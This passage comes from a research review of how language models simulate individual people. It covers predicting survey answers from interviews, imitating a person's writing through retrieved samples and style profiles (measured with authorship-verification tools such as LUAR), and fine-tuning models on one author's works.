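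Prediction accuracy follows a similar pattern. The next table shows agreement with the person beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Questions | Demographics | Interview | Survey answers | Both | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes and voting | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Social and moral attitudes | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
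| Self-descriptions | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Facts and behavior | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

The interview helped Claude most in predicting people's circumstances, and the survey answers helped most in predicting their attitudes. This would be expected if each source mainly helps with questions close to its own content. The survey record had an advantage on attitudes because the researchers usually left related questions in it. For example, when Claude had to predict a person's view of premarital sex, the record still included their view of sex between teenagers.

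Retrieval and inference don't explain the whole gain. On questions that the transcript neither answered nor clearly implied, Claude was still about 5 percentage points more accurate with the interview than with demographics. The researchers don't know why. Claude may have missed some clues when labeling the transcripts, or a general impression of someone's outlook may help even when no single passage points to the answer.

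When the researchers deleted a random 80 percent of the questions and answers from each interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. The shortened transcripts contained roughly 1,300 words from each participant and kept about three quarters of the interview's advantage over demographics. The remaining questions and answers came from throughout the interview, so they still covered many subjects. A 24-minute conversation about one subject, such as childhood, might not work as well.

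Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered accuracy to 68.7 percent but kept 91 percent of the advantage. For survey answers, the content of the transcript therefore mattered much more than its wording. A summary would presumably be a poor substitute for the transcript if the model had to write an email in the person's voice.

### Distortions and the default answer

Richer input also made the simulated sample more like the real one. The researchers measured eight distortions known from earlier studies. The last column shows how much of the gap between the demographic simulations and the human value disappeared when Claude had both the interview and the survey answers.

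| Measure | Demographics | Interview and survey | People | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Spread of answers | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distance between distributions (answer steps) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Share of variance along one dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% | 64% |
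| Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Size of experimental effects relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Excess of money-maximizing choices in games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The median improvement was 53.5 percent, so about half of the typical distortion remained. That can still lead researchers to recruit far too few participants. An experiment on how people assign blame needs 94 participants per condition to detect the real effect reliably. The simulations with both inputs produced an effect about twice as large, so a researcher who relied on them would recruit only 25 per condition.

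The simulated opinions also followed ideology too closely, even though Claude had far more than a party label to go on. Claude seems to have overestimated how well people's politics predict their other views, which fits the earlier finding that models give party too much weight.

Park and colleagues' most direct evidence on sameness comes from repeating the mega-study's comparison, in which the twins' answers were closer to the default answer than to the person's. For 200 participants, they had Claude answer the survey questions without any personal information, then counted how often each simulation agreed with that default and with the person.

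Simulations given only demographics matched the default answer 75 percent of the time and the person's answer 61 percent of the time. With the interview and survey answers, they matched the default 64 percent of the time and the person 73 percent of the time. When the simulations with both inputs departed from the default, they matched the person in 67 percent of cases, compared with 49 percent for those given only demographics.

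An accurate simulation will sometimes match the model's default answer, because people often give that answer too. The participants' own retest answers matched the default about 57 percent of the time. The simulations with both inputs matched it somewhat more often, which suggests that a weaker pull towards the default remained.

### No gain in the economic games

The economic games are the clear exception. None of the five inputs predicted people's choices noticeably better than the average choice did, and the longer inputs had slightly larger errors than the short ones.

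In the trust game, a player decides how much of $3 to send to a stranger. The amount triples, and the stranger decides how much to return. Participants sent 68 percent of their money on average. Claude sent 50 percent without personal information and 52 percent with the interview and survey answers. In the public goods game, four players decide how much to pay into a shared pot, which doubles and is then split equally. Participants paid in 74 percent, while Claude paid in 50 percent without personal information and 56 percent with the interview and survey answers.

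Results differed in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players chooses whether to cooperate or to gain at the other's expense. Among participants, 64 percent cooperated. Claude always cooperated by default and almost always did so when given demographics, but it cooperated 70 percent of the time when given both inputs. This improvement doesn't show up in the table's measure of money-maximizing choices, which counts errors in only one direction. When the researchers counted errors in both directions, the two inputs together closed 42 percent of the gap, with almost all of the improvement coming from this game.

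The richer inputs slightly improved predictions of who would be more generous than others. Averaged over the five games, the correlation across people rose from 0.04 with demographics to 0.11 with both inputs, still far below the retest correlation of 0.44.

A likely reason is that the interviews contain little about how people play such games. No transcript stated how its speaker would play, and Claude found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5 percent of cases. If nothing in a two-hour interview bears on the question, the model can rely on its default almost as much as it does with a one-line description.

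### Long records that helped less

The mega-study's records contained more than 500 answers per person, but they helped far less than the interviews did. In the analysis by Ahn and colleagues, GPT-4.1 explained 0.10 percent of the variance in people's deviations without personal information, 2.19 percent with the 14 demographic answers and 4.44 percent with the full record. The 14 demographic answers contributed almost as much as the remaining 500 or so.

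The regression that reached 9.00 percent with the same records was a ridge regression, a standard method that limits the weight it gives to each of many predictors. Its lead over the language model was larger on questions from the original survey, Twin-2K-500, where it reached 15.35 percent and the language model reached 5.28 percent.

This comparison favors the regression, because it uses other people's data to estimate how each of the 500 answers relates to the one being predicted. If people who dislike risk also tend to reject a certain kind of advertisement, the regression can detect that link in the data, while the language model has to rely on general knowledge. Even so, the regression left more than 90 percent of the variance in the mega-study unexplained. Some of that variance is noise, but the rest suggests that the records contained little about many of the topics in the new studies.

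Park and colleagues found a similar advantage for methods that learn from other people's answers. They trained decision trees on participants' survey answers and demographics, and the trees were right 72.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.3 percent for Claude with the survey answers. Claude matched them only when it also had the interview. But the trees needed training answers from about 200 people to match Claude with either the interview or the survey answers. Claude needed no training answers, which is an advantage when a question is new.

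More reasoning does not seem to make predictions from a person's record much more accurate. In a test with 64 participants, Park and colleagues varied how long Claude reasoned and whether it had to write its reasoning out. Its interview-based predictions stayed between 72.3 and 72.4 percent accurate across all 177 survey questions.

### Richer profiles of invented people

Predictions can even be less accurate when personas are more detailed. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) compared short personas with the detailed customer profiles that marketers use, which describe habits and motives as well as demographics. In predictions of user behavior across several industries, personas with only age and gender were right 61.80 percent of the time, compared with 52.66 percent for automatically generated customer profiles and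 50.74 percent for profiles that experts had written for particular brands.

The researchers also measured how far apart personas were in the models' internal activations. They started with personas that gave only age and gender, then added education, decision-making style and background. For each persona, they averaged the activations over the model's responses to a fixed set of questions. In one Qwen model, the average distance between personas was about 60 percent smaller for the most detailed personas than for the simplest. Tests with longer and reworded prompts suggested that prompt length alone was not the cause.

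This is good evidence that adding attributes does not necessarily make personas more distinct, but weaker evidence against long profiles of real people. A customer profile describes a type of buyer, so its extra details may be wrong for many of the people whose behavior the model has to predict. An interview adds true statements by the person who will later answer the questions. The study also found that some combinations of attributes stayed accurate after a lot of elaboration, while weak ones stayed weak, so the choice of attributes seems to have mattered more than their number.

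Invented backstories have a similar limitation, although they serve a different purpose. In a method called Anthology, a language model writes many first-person life stories, which researchers match to survey respondents by demographics and use as prompts. A simulated nurse might get several paragraphs about her childhood, divorce and night shifts instead of a line with her age and job.

Such backstories can improve a simulated population by giving people with the same demographics reasons to answer differently. Ahn and colleagues cite a more recent method, Anamnesis, whose backstories matched human opinion distributions more closely than standard persona prompts did. This is useful to a pollster who wants realistic variety but has no interviews.

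But a backstory adds no information about the real nurse. It is generated from her demographics and random choices, so it can convey no more about her than a short description can.

The story may describe her basement flooding, and the model may correctly infer that such a person would worry about the climate. But the real nurse may live on the ninth floor and have no basement. Matching more stories to her demographics doesn't help, because the procedure doesn't show which of them is true of her.

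### A person's own words on the same subject

*PersonaTwin* (Chen, Lalor and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of a person's attributes from the effect of their own statements. It uses data from more than 8,500 people who gave free-text answers to four questions about health care, including what made them anxious about visiting the doctor and why they trusted or distrusted their physician. The dataset also contains demographics, health habits and psychological measures.

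GPT-4o and Llama-3-70b wrote each person's answers under several conditions. The prompt contained either no personal information, the person's attributes, or the attributes and the person's real answers to the other three questions. For comparison, the researchers also ran a condition in which the prompt included the answer the model was supposed to write.

They compared the generated answers with the real ones by embedding similarity. On one of the three embedding models, GPT-4o's average over the four questions was 0.52 without personal information, 0.51 with the attributes and 0.54 with the person's other three answers. The average was only 0.57 even when the prompt contained the real answer, so the score has little room to rise and is a poor guide to how much the model learned about the person.

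A second test showed a larger difference. The researchers trained a smaller language model to make predictions about people from the texts. When the texts came from the real respondents, its predictions correlated at 0.41 with the true values. With GPT-4o's texts, the correlation was 0.03 without personal information, 0.12 with the attributes and 0.27 with the other three answers. Llama's results were similar, at 0.03, 0.10 and 0.30.

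The person's own answers therefore added more than the list of attributes did. But this is a favorable case, because they came from the same short questionnaire about health care. Someone's explanation of why they distrust their doctor probably helps predict what makes them anxious in the waiting room, but it would be much less useful for predicting their view of a luxury handbag.

### Why the results differ

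Using a better model explains part of the accuracy that Park and colleagues report, but almost none of the gain from richer input. Their current results come from Claude Opus 5.5, while the mega-study relied mainly on GPT-4.1. They also ran all five conditions with GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-4.1. Moving from demographics to the interview and survey answers raised accuracy by 12.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 12.4 with Claude. Claude was about 4 points more accurate on average across the five conditions.

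GPT-4o did better than the newer Claude model on two measures. When the models were given only demographics, GPT-4o's answers had 94% of the spread of human answers, compared with 70% for Claude's. GPT-4o also exaggerated the experimental effects less.

The choice of score explains more of the disagreement. In the mega-study, using the full record instead of demographics raised accuracy by only 0.002. It doubled the explained variance in people's deviations, but the doubled figure was still only 4.44 percent. On the personality test, demographic simulations had a correlation of 0.73 even though their errors were no smaller than those of a constant prediction.

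A difference in scoring can't explain the whole gap between the two studies' results. On survey questions with ordered answers, the simulations given the interview and survey answers had an average correlation across people of 0.64, compared with about 0.2 in the mega-study. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Park and colleagues estimated the correlation between the attitudes behind the answers, which is usually higher than the correlation between the answers themselves. That adjustment is unlikely to account for such a large difference.

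The best explanation for the rest is how closely the profile's subject matter matches the question's. The interviews covered work, religion, family and politics, as does the General Social Survey. In the mega-study, the profiles contained personality test results and economic preferences, but the questions were about people's reactions to hiring algorithms, luxury goods and headlines they had not seen before.

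The same pattern appears within individual studies. The interviews helped with facts about people's lives but not with the games. The earlier results on feelings of control in the mega-study and on policy views in Twin-2K-500 also fit this pattern. These comparisons are more convincing than those between studies because the model and method stay the same, but the questions still differ in other ways, such as how consistently people answer them.

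A stricter test would remove every question on the same subject from a person's survey record and measure how far accuracy falls. Park and colleagues describe this test, but their main survey results exclude only the questions being predicted. Their personality results come closer to the stricter test, because the model was never given another item on the same trait. The survey answers still reduced the error from 0.65 to 0.49, so a record can help predict an answer even when it contains no closely similar question.

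For someone deciding what to collect, an interview's subject therefore probably matters more than its length. Park and colleagues paid participants $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys. They consider this worthwhile if the simulation will be used for many purposes within the subjects covered, but not if the interview is about fashion and the simulation is asked about exercise.

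## Imitating a person from samples of their writing

An interview can help a model predict the nurse's answers, but to write an email in her voice, the model also needs information about how she writes, which her old emails contain. Those emails also cover her usual topics and include sentences the model could copy. A generated email can therefore resemble hers in style, subject or copied wording, but only the resemblance in style shows that the model can write like her.

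### How personal text reaches the prompt

The simplest method is to paste the same few samples into every prompt. Another is to have a model read the samples and describe their style in a profile. For someone's emails, the profile might list clipped openings, stray commas and a habit of signing with initials. The model that writes the new email then gets the profile, alone or with the samples.

Retrieval picks different samples for each task. Suppose the nurse wants to write to her insurer about her flooded basement. The software works as follows:

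1. It stores each of her past emails as a separate record.
2. It indexes the words in each record, or turns the record into an embedding.
3. It processes the new task, "email to insurer about flood damage", in the same way.
4. It scores every record against the task. BM25, a standard word-based method, favors records that share rare words with the task. Embedding methods compare the two lists of numbers.
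5. It pastes the records with the highest scores, often three or four, into the prompt.

The model will probably see her earlier emails about insurance or the basement. None of these steps accounts for style, so the model has to infer what to learn from the samples.

*Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (Patel, Kini and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on research abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts. Three models wrote each text from a short brief, and the paper used three measures of how much the wording overlapped with what the person had actually written. In all 27 combinations of task, model and measure, the four most relevant samples of a person's writing worked better than four random samples by the same person.

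The models also filled in a style profile with 28 aspects, from hedging to punctuation, which helped as a checklist for revising a draft. Drafting from the samples and then revising twice against the profile beat ordinary retrieval in 25 of the 27 comparisons, by 10.2 percent on average. But the profile could not replace the samples, since writing from the profile alone gave worse results in all 27.

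Some profiles recorded real habits. One music reviewer's profile included a fixed sign-off and a metaphor about songs "nosing their way" somewhere, and both appeared in a review that the model had not seen. Other profile entries described patterns that appeared only because the sample was small. A researcher's profile, based on four impersonal abstracts, included an instruction to avoid the first person, but the researcher's next abstract used "we propose". Some systems use both profiles and writing samples, each for a different purpose. *CARD* (2026), for example, relies on profile summaries for style and on retrieved posts for the topic.

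### What LaMP measures

The retrieval approach comes from LaMP, a benchmark that Salemi and colleagues published in 2024. Three of its seven tasks ask for a label or rating, and four ask for a short text (*Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation*, 2024). *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) uses the six tasks with public data: identifying citations, tagging movies, rating products, writing headlines, writing paper titles and rephrasing tweets. Depending on the task, the average person's record contains from about 16 tweets to more than 180 reviews. For the writing tasks, BM25 usually retrieves three of the person's past items, and researchers compare the model's output with the headline, title or tweet that the person wrote (*Rethinking Personalized Generation*, 2026).

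Better retrieval still improves the scores. In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to decide how many records, if any, each request needs. Qwen3.5-9B got 68.6 percent of citation questions right with this method, compared with 64.5 percent with ordinary embedding retrieval. For movie tags, the figures were 53.9 and 49.8 percent. But when ordinary retrieval supplied ten records instead of five, the share of requests on which personal records did more harm than good rose from 23.2 to 31.7 percent.

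These scores barely measure whether the output sounds like the person. A movie tag has no style, and the writing tasks are usually scored with ROUGE. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) defines ROUGE-1 as the overlap in single words between the output and the reference, and ROUGE-L as the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. Suppose the nurse titled a post "ugh, flooded again". The title "Basement flooded again" shares two of its three words with hers and scores 0.67 on ROUGE-1. "Argh, water everywhere" scores 0, although it sounds more like her.

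Liu and colleagues also tested how much it matters whose records the model gets. They set output quality with a person's own records at 100. Quality fell only to 99.1 when they replaced those records with similar ones from other users, and to 98.0 when they used someone else's whole profile. Other people's headlines are apparently almost as useful as a person's own, probably because they show the model what a headline should look like.

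A more sensitive measure showed that the records did contain information specific to the person. When the prompt included the person's own records, the model gave each token of their real text a probability about 4 percent higher than without records. With someone else's profile, the gain was only about 0.5 percent.

### Two reference points for authorship similarity

Authorship similarity measures likeness more directly. It is a score from a model trained to tell whether two texts have the same author. Several of the studies below use LUAR, a model trained on Reddit posts to give similar embeddings to texts by the same person. The score is the cosine similarity between the two texts' embeddings.

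A score of 0.5 is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers also score pairs of human texts. These pairs show how similar one person's texts are to each other and how similar texts by different people are. If an imitation of the nurse scores no higher against her writing than a stranger's text does, it has not captured her style by this measure.

Sawant (2026), in *PERSONALBENCH*, calculated both reference points for 50 bloggers who wrote between 1999 and 2004. Using sets of five posts, the average similarity was 0.756 between sets by the same author and 0.626 between sets by different authors. To check that LUAR works on blogs, Sawant calculated the AUC, the probability that a random same-author pair scores higher than a random different-author pair (0.5 is chance). It was 0.76 for single posts and 0.96 for sets of five.

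Qwen 3 32B then wrote five posts for each blogger with each of four methods, each from a neutral summary of a real post. The first method used no personal data, the second added five samples, and the third used only a style profile. The fourth combined samples and style statistics with examples of other authors' writing to avoid. A second model, GLM-4 32B, checked each post for five of the blogger's stylistic traits and judged whether the blogger could have written it.

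| Posts | Authorship similarity | Traits present | Judged same author |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personal data | 0.484 | 38% | 22% |
| Five samples | 0.508 | 43% | 31% |
| Style profile | 0.502 | 54% | 29% |
| Samples and contrasts | 0.494 | 45% | 36% |
| Another blogger | 0.626 | 39% | 7% |
| The blogger | 0.756 | 43% | 30% |

A random stranger's writing scores as more similar to the blogger's on LUAR than any of the imitations do. The samples raised similarity by 0.024, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

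One blogger marked an anniversary with a list of links to posts from a year earlier, under the title "Journey Inside My Mind". The post written from the style profile began with "Cheers!!!" and reflected on how quickly time passes. It matched some of the blogger's informality, but a reader of the blog would have noticed that it had no list of links.

### Different from each other, but far from the target

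LUAR could still distinguish posts imitating one blogger from posts imitating another, with an AUC of 0.918. This is consistent with the low similarity scores, because those scores compare each imitation with the blogger's own writing, not with imitations of other bloggers.

Suppose we plot texts by how chatty they are (x) and how much they read like a language model's writing (y). The nurse is at (2, 0) and the teacher at (6, 0). The model's imitation of the nurse is at (3.5, 10) and its imitation of the teacher at (4.5, 10). If repeated attempts land close to the same points, the two imitations are easy to tell apart, and the nurse's is correctly the less chatty one. But the nurse's own writing is much closer to the teacher's (4 units) than to the model's imitation of her (about 10 units).

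Sawant's figures fit this pattern. Generated posts had an average similarity of 0.932 when they imitated the same blogger and 0.858 when they imitated different bloggers. Both figures are higher than the similarity between one real blogger's own posts. Compared with real posts, the imitations scored 0.497 with their target and 0.459 with other bloggers, so they were slightly more similar to their target (AUC 0.632).

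Subject matter may partly explain even the AUC of 0.918. Every summary came from the target's own posts, so imitations of a blogger who wrote mostly about baseball would share a topic as well as a style.

The distance from human writing is also uncertain. The bloggers wrote whatever they liked, while the model wrote two or three paragraphs on a set topic, and LUAR was not trained on generated text. Both models were also fairly small and compressed to 4 bits. When Sawant repeated the test on ten bloggers with GLM-4 32B as the writer, similarity ranged from 0.417 to 0.576, still below the level for strangers. These results are not enough to support Sawant's broader suggestion that prompting cannot remove a model's own style.

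### A leaking prompt and a circular judge

In a separate test, Sawant replaced the neutral summary in the writing task with the first sentence of the real post, which revealed some of the blogger's vocabulary and punctuation. The judge then accepted 50 percent of the posts written without personal data as the blogger's, compared with 22 percent when the task used a summary. Adding five samples lowered the share of traits present by 8 percentage points when the task used first sentences, but raised it by 5 points when it used summaries.

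The judge's test was also flawed, because posts written from a style profile showed 54 percent of the traits meant to identify the blogger, while the blogger's own posts showed only 43 percent. The judge chose these traits by reading some of the blogger's posts and listing distinctive habits. The profile method begins in almost the same way, so the profile gives the writing model roughly what the judge will look for. When the judge listed traits again for the same blogger, only about two of the five were the same on average.

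Simple word counts were misleading in another way. Sawant compared how often texts used 60 common words such as "the" and "of", a traditional marker of authorship. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026), an earlier report on the same experiment, gives a similarity of 0.742 for texts by the same author and 0.695 for texts by different authors. Posts that a model wrote without any personal data scored 0.741, so by this measure they matched the bloggers' writing about as closely as the bloggers' own posts did.

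### Six models and one hundred reviewers

Larger commercial models had the same difficulty, with one apparent exception. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models that were current in January 2026. Each model was given three Amazon reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and wrote a new review of a different kind of product. The test used 100 reviewers and produced 400 reviews per model.

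Distance here is 1 minus LUAR similarity, so a lower number means a closer match. Human reviews were 0.197 apart on average when the same person wrote them and 0.371 apart when different people did. A threshold of 0.265 best separated same-author pairs from different-author pairs, and an imitation passed if its distance to the person's reviews was below that.

The table shows how many imitations passed and how many sentences exactly matched a sentence in the samples. The last row compares one half of each person's reviews with the other half.

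| Source | Passed | Exact matches, simple prompt | Exact matches, copying forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 38 | 2 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 34 | 47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0% | 13 | 1 |
| The reviewers | | 58 | |

Gemini copied between three and four whole sentences per review on average, even when the prompt told it not to. It also adapted others, such as changing "fitbit" to "the developers" in a reviewer's phrase "convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part". Gupta and Ishihara conclude that copying largely explains Gemini's lead. The evidence is strong but indirect, because they did not remove the copied sentences and score the reviews again.

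Real people also repeat phrases, even in reviews of quite different products. Most of the other models reused fewer phrases than the reviewers did, so an imitation can also fail by using a person's favorite expressions too rarely. An imitation should repeat phrases about as often as the author does, so the human row of the table is a better standard than zero.

The test was relatively easy in one respect, because the researchers picked the 100 most consistent writers from a pool of 2,144. Each person's selected reviews were only 0.131 apart on average, while Gemini's average distance was 0.300, more than twice that. Within the group, all the models except DeepSeek imitated the more consistent writers more closely, but how unusual a writer's style was made no reliable difference.

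Each model also kept recognizable habits while imitating a hundred different people, which helps explain why its imitations sound alike. A classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs identified which of the six models, or a human, had written a review. It was 87 percent accurate on reviewers whose texts it had not seen in training, compared with about 14 percent for random guessing.

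### Everyday authors in four genres

How well imitation seems to work depends heavily on the genre. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 400 ordinary authors of news articles, emails, forum posts and blogs. The models wrote from a summary of a real text, with or without five random samples of its author's writing. A classifier trained on the authors' real texts then picked the five people most likely to have written each output. The table shows how often the right person was among those five for Gemini 2.0 Flash's outputs.

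| Genre | No samples | Five samples | Real texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 88% | 92% | 95% |
| Email | 29% | 60% | 80% |
| Forum posts | 19% | 36% | 90% |
| Blogs | 20% | 44% | 96% |

The model did almost as well on news without samples of the journalist's writing as with them, so its near-perfect result there may not reflect imitation. Journalists tend to cover particular subjects, and a summary of an article about oil prices may be enough to suggest who wrote it. The samples helped much more in the other genres. That gain must come from the samples because the summary was the same with and without them, although some of it could still be due to copied phrases or recurring subjects.

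Increasing the number of samples from two to ten brought little further improvement. In a smaller test with three models, choosing samples on the same topic as the new text lowered the share of emails matched to the right author from 69 to 36 percent, and the share of blog posts from 44 to 22 percent.

This seems to conflict with Patel and colleagues, who found that relevant samples worked better than random ones. But their measures counted words shared with the real text, and samples on the same subject naturally supply more of those words. Wang and colleagues suggest that the drop occurs because samples on one topic show too little of the author's range. That may be right, but a separate measure of style barely changed in the same test, so the drop may partly reflect how the classifier works. Either way, choosing samples by topic is doubtful if the goal is to sound like someone.

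### Too varied to be one person

Topic is less of a problem if every imitation has the same content. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, gave GPT-4o one email, one text message and one tweet, and had it rewrite each in the style of many different people. They then used six authorship verification methods to compare the rewrites with real writing by the person being imitated. Three of the methods first replaced most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with part-of-speech labels, which removes most of the topic and leaves grammar, common words and punctuation.

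The methods rejected most of the imitations, although AdHominem was often undecided. More elaborate prompts made no consistent difference. For some methods, the imitations were easier to reject than texts by other people. On emails, LUAR's rate of correct rejections was 69 percent higher for imitations than for emails by another person.

Part of the explanation is that GPT-4o's vocabulary was too varied. Its texts repeated fewer words and were less predictable than the real authors' texts in all three genres. A person tends to reuse the same few phrases, so a rewrite with little repetition doesn't look like one person's work. Most of the models that Gupta and Ishihara tested also had low rates of repetition.

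Zeng and Nini point out that LUAR and a similar method may partly be detecting machine-written text in general. That would also help explain why imitations score lower on LUAR than strangers' writing in Sawant's study. A low score therefore shows that the text is unlike the author's, but not how much of the difference is specific to that author.

### What samples add to a description

Writing samples clearly help a model more than no personal information does, but their advantage over a description depends on the measure. Samples did better than a style profile in Patel and colleagues' comparisons of wording, while Sawant found no real difference between the two in authorship similarity (0.508 and 0.502). Both profiles came from the person's own writing, so a line with the nurse's age and job would presumably do worse, since it doesn't describe how she writes.

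A model can also recognize a person's writing better than it can produce it. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gave models the past posts of 2,000 users of a Chinese social network and a new post to reply to. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the user's real reply from four options 53.9 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. When it had to write the reply, it scored 37.5 percent on a similar four-way test judged by GPT-5. Across all the tasks, which also included private chats and fictional characters, models did best on word choice and consistent opinions and worst on tone and recalling personal details. The samples evidently contain information about the person that the model can use to choose a reply but doesn't fully use when it writes one.

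Testing whether a model has learned someone's style requires ruling out other reasons for a resemblance. Comparing its output with a control that uses a neutral summary and no writing samples shows how much of the resemblance comes from the topic. *Comparative Personalization for Multi-document Summarization* (2025) describes how to check the measure of style with paraphrases. If a paraphrase keeps what the writer said but changes how they said it, a good measure of style should score the original higher, while a measure of content should score the two almost the same.

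Copying should be checked separately, against how often the author normally repeats themselves. Replacing the author's samples with another person's, as Liu and colleagues did for LaMP, shows whether the gain depends on the author at all. Using several measures also helps. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that combinations of different measures consistently worked better than any single one across eight writing tasks.

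None of the authorship studies described here combined all these checks. Sawant used neutral summaries but did not count copied sentences, so it is unclear whether the small gain from samples came from style. Gupta and Ishihara counted copied sentences but had no condition without samples, so they could not measure how much closer the samples brought each model to the author's writing.

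## Fine-tuning on one person or on many

When a model imitates someone from samples in the prompt, its own writing habits usually remain visible in the text. Fine-tuning might remove them because it changes the weights that produce them. Researchers fine-tune models on people's data in two ways. Some train a model on one person's texts so that it writes like that person, which is called author-specific fine-tuning. Others train a model on many people's answers so that it gets better at predicting how people will answer, including people who weren't in the training data.

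Author-specific fine-tuning for the nurse from Ohio would require a large archive of her emails and produce a model useful only for imitating her. A model trained on many people's answers needs no data from her. It learns how characteristics and opinions tend to go together but nothing about her in particular, so the user has to describe her in the prompt.

### One adapter per person

A layer of a language model multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by a matrix of weights W. Full fine-tuning can change every number in W. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves W as it is and learns a correction ΔW, which is the product of two much smaller matrices:

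output = (W + ΔW)x, where ΔW = BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 weights. With an adapter of rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.78 percent as many as W, but the correction can change the layer's output in at most 16 independent directions.

Training adjusts A and B to make the tokens in the nurse's emails more probable. If she often opens with "quick q", for example, the probability of "quick" at the start of an email might rise from 0.01 to 0.2.

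A company could keep one copy of the base model and load a different small adapter for each customer. Park and colleagues trained one rank-16 adapter for all their participants, with 117 million numbers for a model with 27 billion weights. At two bytes per number, a thousand personal adapters of that size would take up about 234 gigabytes, compared with 54 terabytes for a thousand copies of the model.

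Besides storage, each author needs a separate training run, and another whenever new writing arrives, as Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weightless Fine-Tuning*. Training on a narrow set of personal texts can also make a model lose some of its general abilities.

### Fifty authors and their imitators

The most striking evidence for author-specific fine-tuning comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), a study of literary fiction and nonfiction. The researchers chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. They hired 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programs, to write excerpts of up to 450 words in those authors' styles. Each prompt specified the excerpt's content.

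Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions and a few examples of the author's work. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT on the author's complete works.

Readers then compared one human excerpt with one AI excerpt, without knowing which was which. They chose the one closer to the author's style and the one that was better written. The expert readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own excerpts, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people recruited online. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that readers favored the AI text.

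| Readers and question | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| Experts, quality | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 16.65 |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 5.42 |

On style, experts chose the fine-tuned AI text 74 percent of the time, according to the model-based estimate. The odds of choosing it were therefore 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8, and the odds of choosing the human text were the inverse, about 0.35. Dividing the first by the second gives roughly 8, so the odds ratio of 8.16 doesn't mean that experts chose the AI text eight times as often. On quality, they chose the AI text 58 percent of the time, a much smaller advantage.

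A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports the same reversal. Experts preferred the human text in 82.7 percent of cases when the models were prompted, but preferred the AI text in 62 percent after fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning also seems to have removed many of the habits that make a model's imitations of different people sound alike. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text, flagged 97 percent of the prompted excerpts but 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, expert readers tended to reject those that Pangram scored as most likely to be AI-generated. Stylistic features, especially clichés, accounted for about 16 percent of this link between Pangram's scores and readers' rejections before fine-tuning and 1.3 percent after, which is indistinguishable from zero.

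Readers favored the fine-tuned model on style for 29 of the 30 authors and on quality for 28, so the result isn't explained by a few authors who are easy to imitate.

### What the novelists don't show

The readers compared the AI text with another person's imitation of the author, which is an easier standard to beat than the author's own writing. A fine-tuned model could write more like Atwood than a talented graduate student does and still be easy to tell apart from Atwood. The authorship tests in the previous section compared AI text with the person's real texts, so their results are not directly comparable with these.

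The study also changes both the training method and the amount of text. The prompted models were given a few excerpts, while the fine-tuned model was trained on everything the author had published, so some of the improvement may come from having far more text. Separating the two effects would require comparing a model given the books in a long prompt with the same model fine-tuned on those books.

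Published authors are also unusual targets because a general-purpose model has probably already seen their books, along with reviews and discussions of them. Fine-tuning on their work may partly draw on that knowledge, whereas the nurse's emails are presumably new to the model.

The nurse also has much less text. The cost per author ranged from $25 to $276, with a median of $81. Training cost $25 per million tokens and generating 100,000 words cost $3, so the median was about 3 million training tokens and the minimum about 0.9 million, counting any repeated passes through the same text. If the nurse has saved 500 emails of 150 words each, she has roughly 100,000 tokens, about a ninth of that minimum.

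Chakrabarty and colleagues found almost no relationship between the amount of training text and readers' preferences. This doesn't show that an archive as small as hers would work as well, because none of the authors in their study had one that small.

### Cheaper training and less copying

Two methods from 2026 address the practical problems of training on one person's writing. Zhang and colleagues try to reproduce the effect of fine-tuning without changing the model's weights. Their method changes the raw score of each possible next token while the model is writing:

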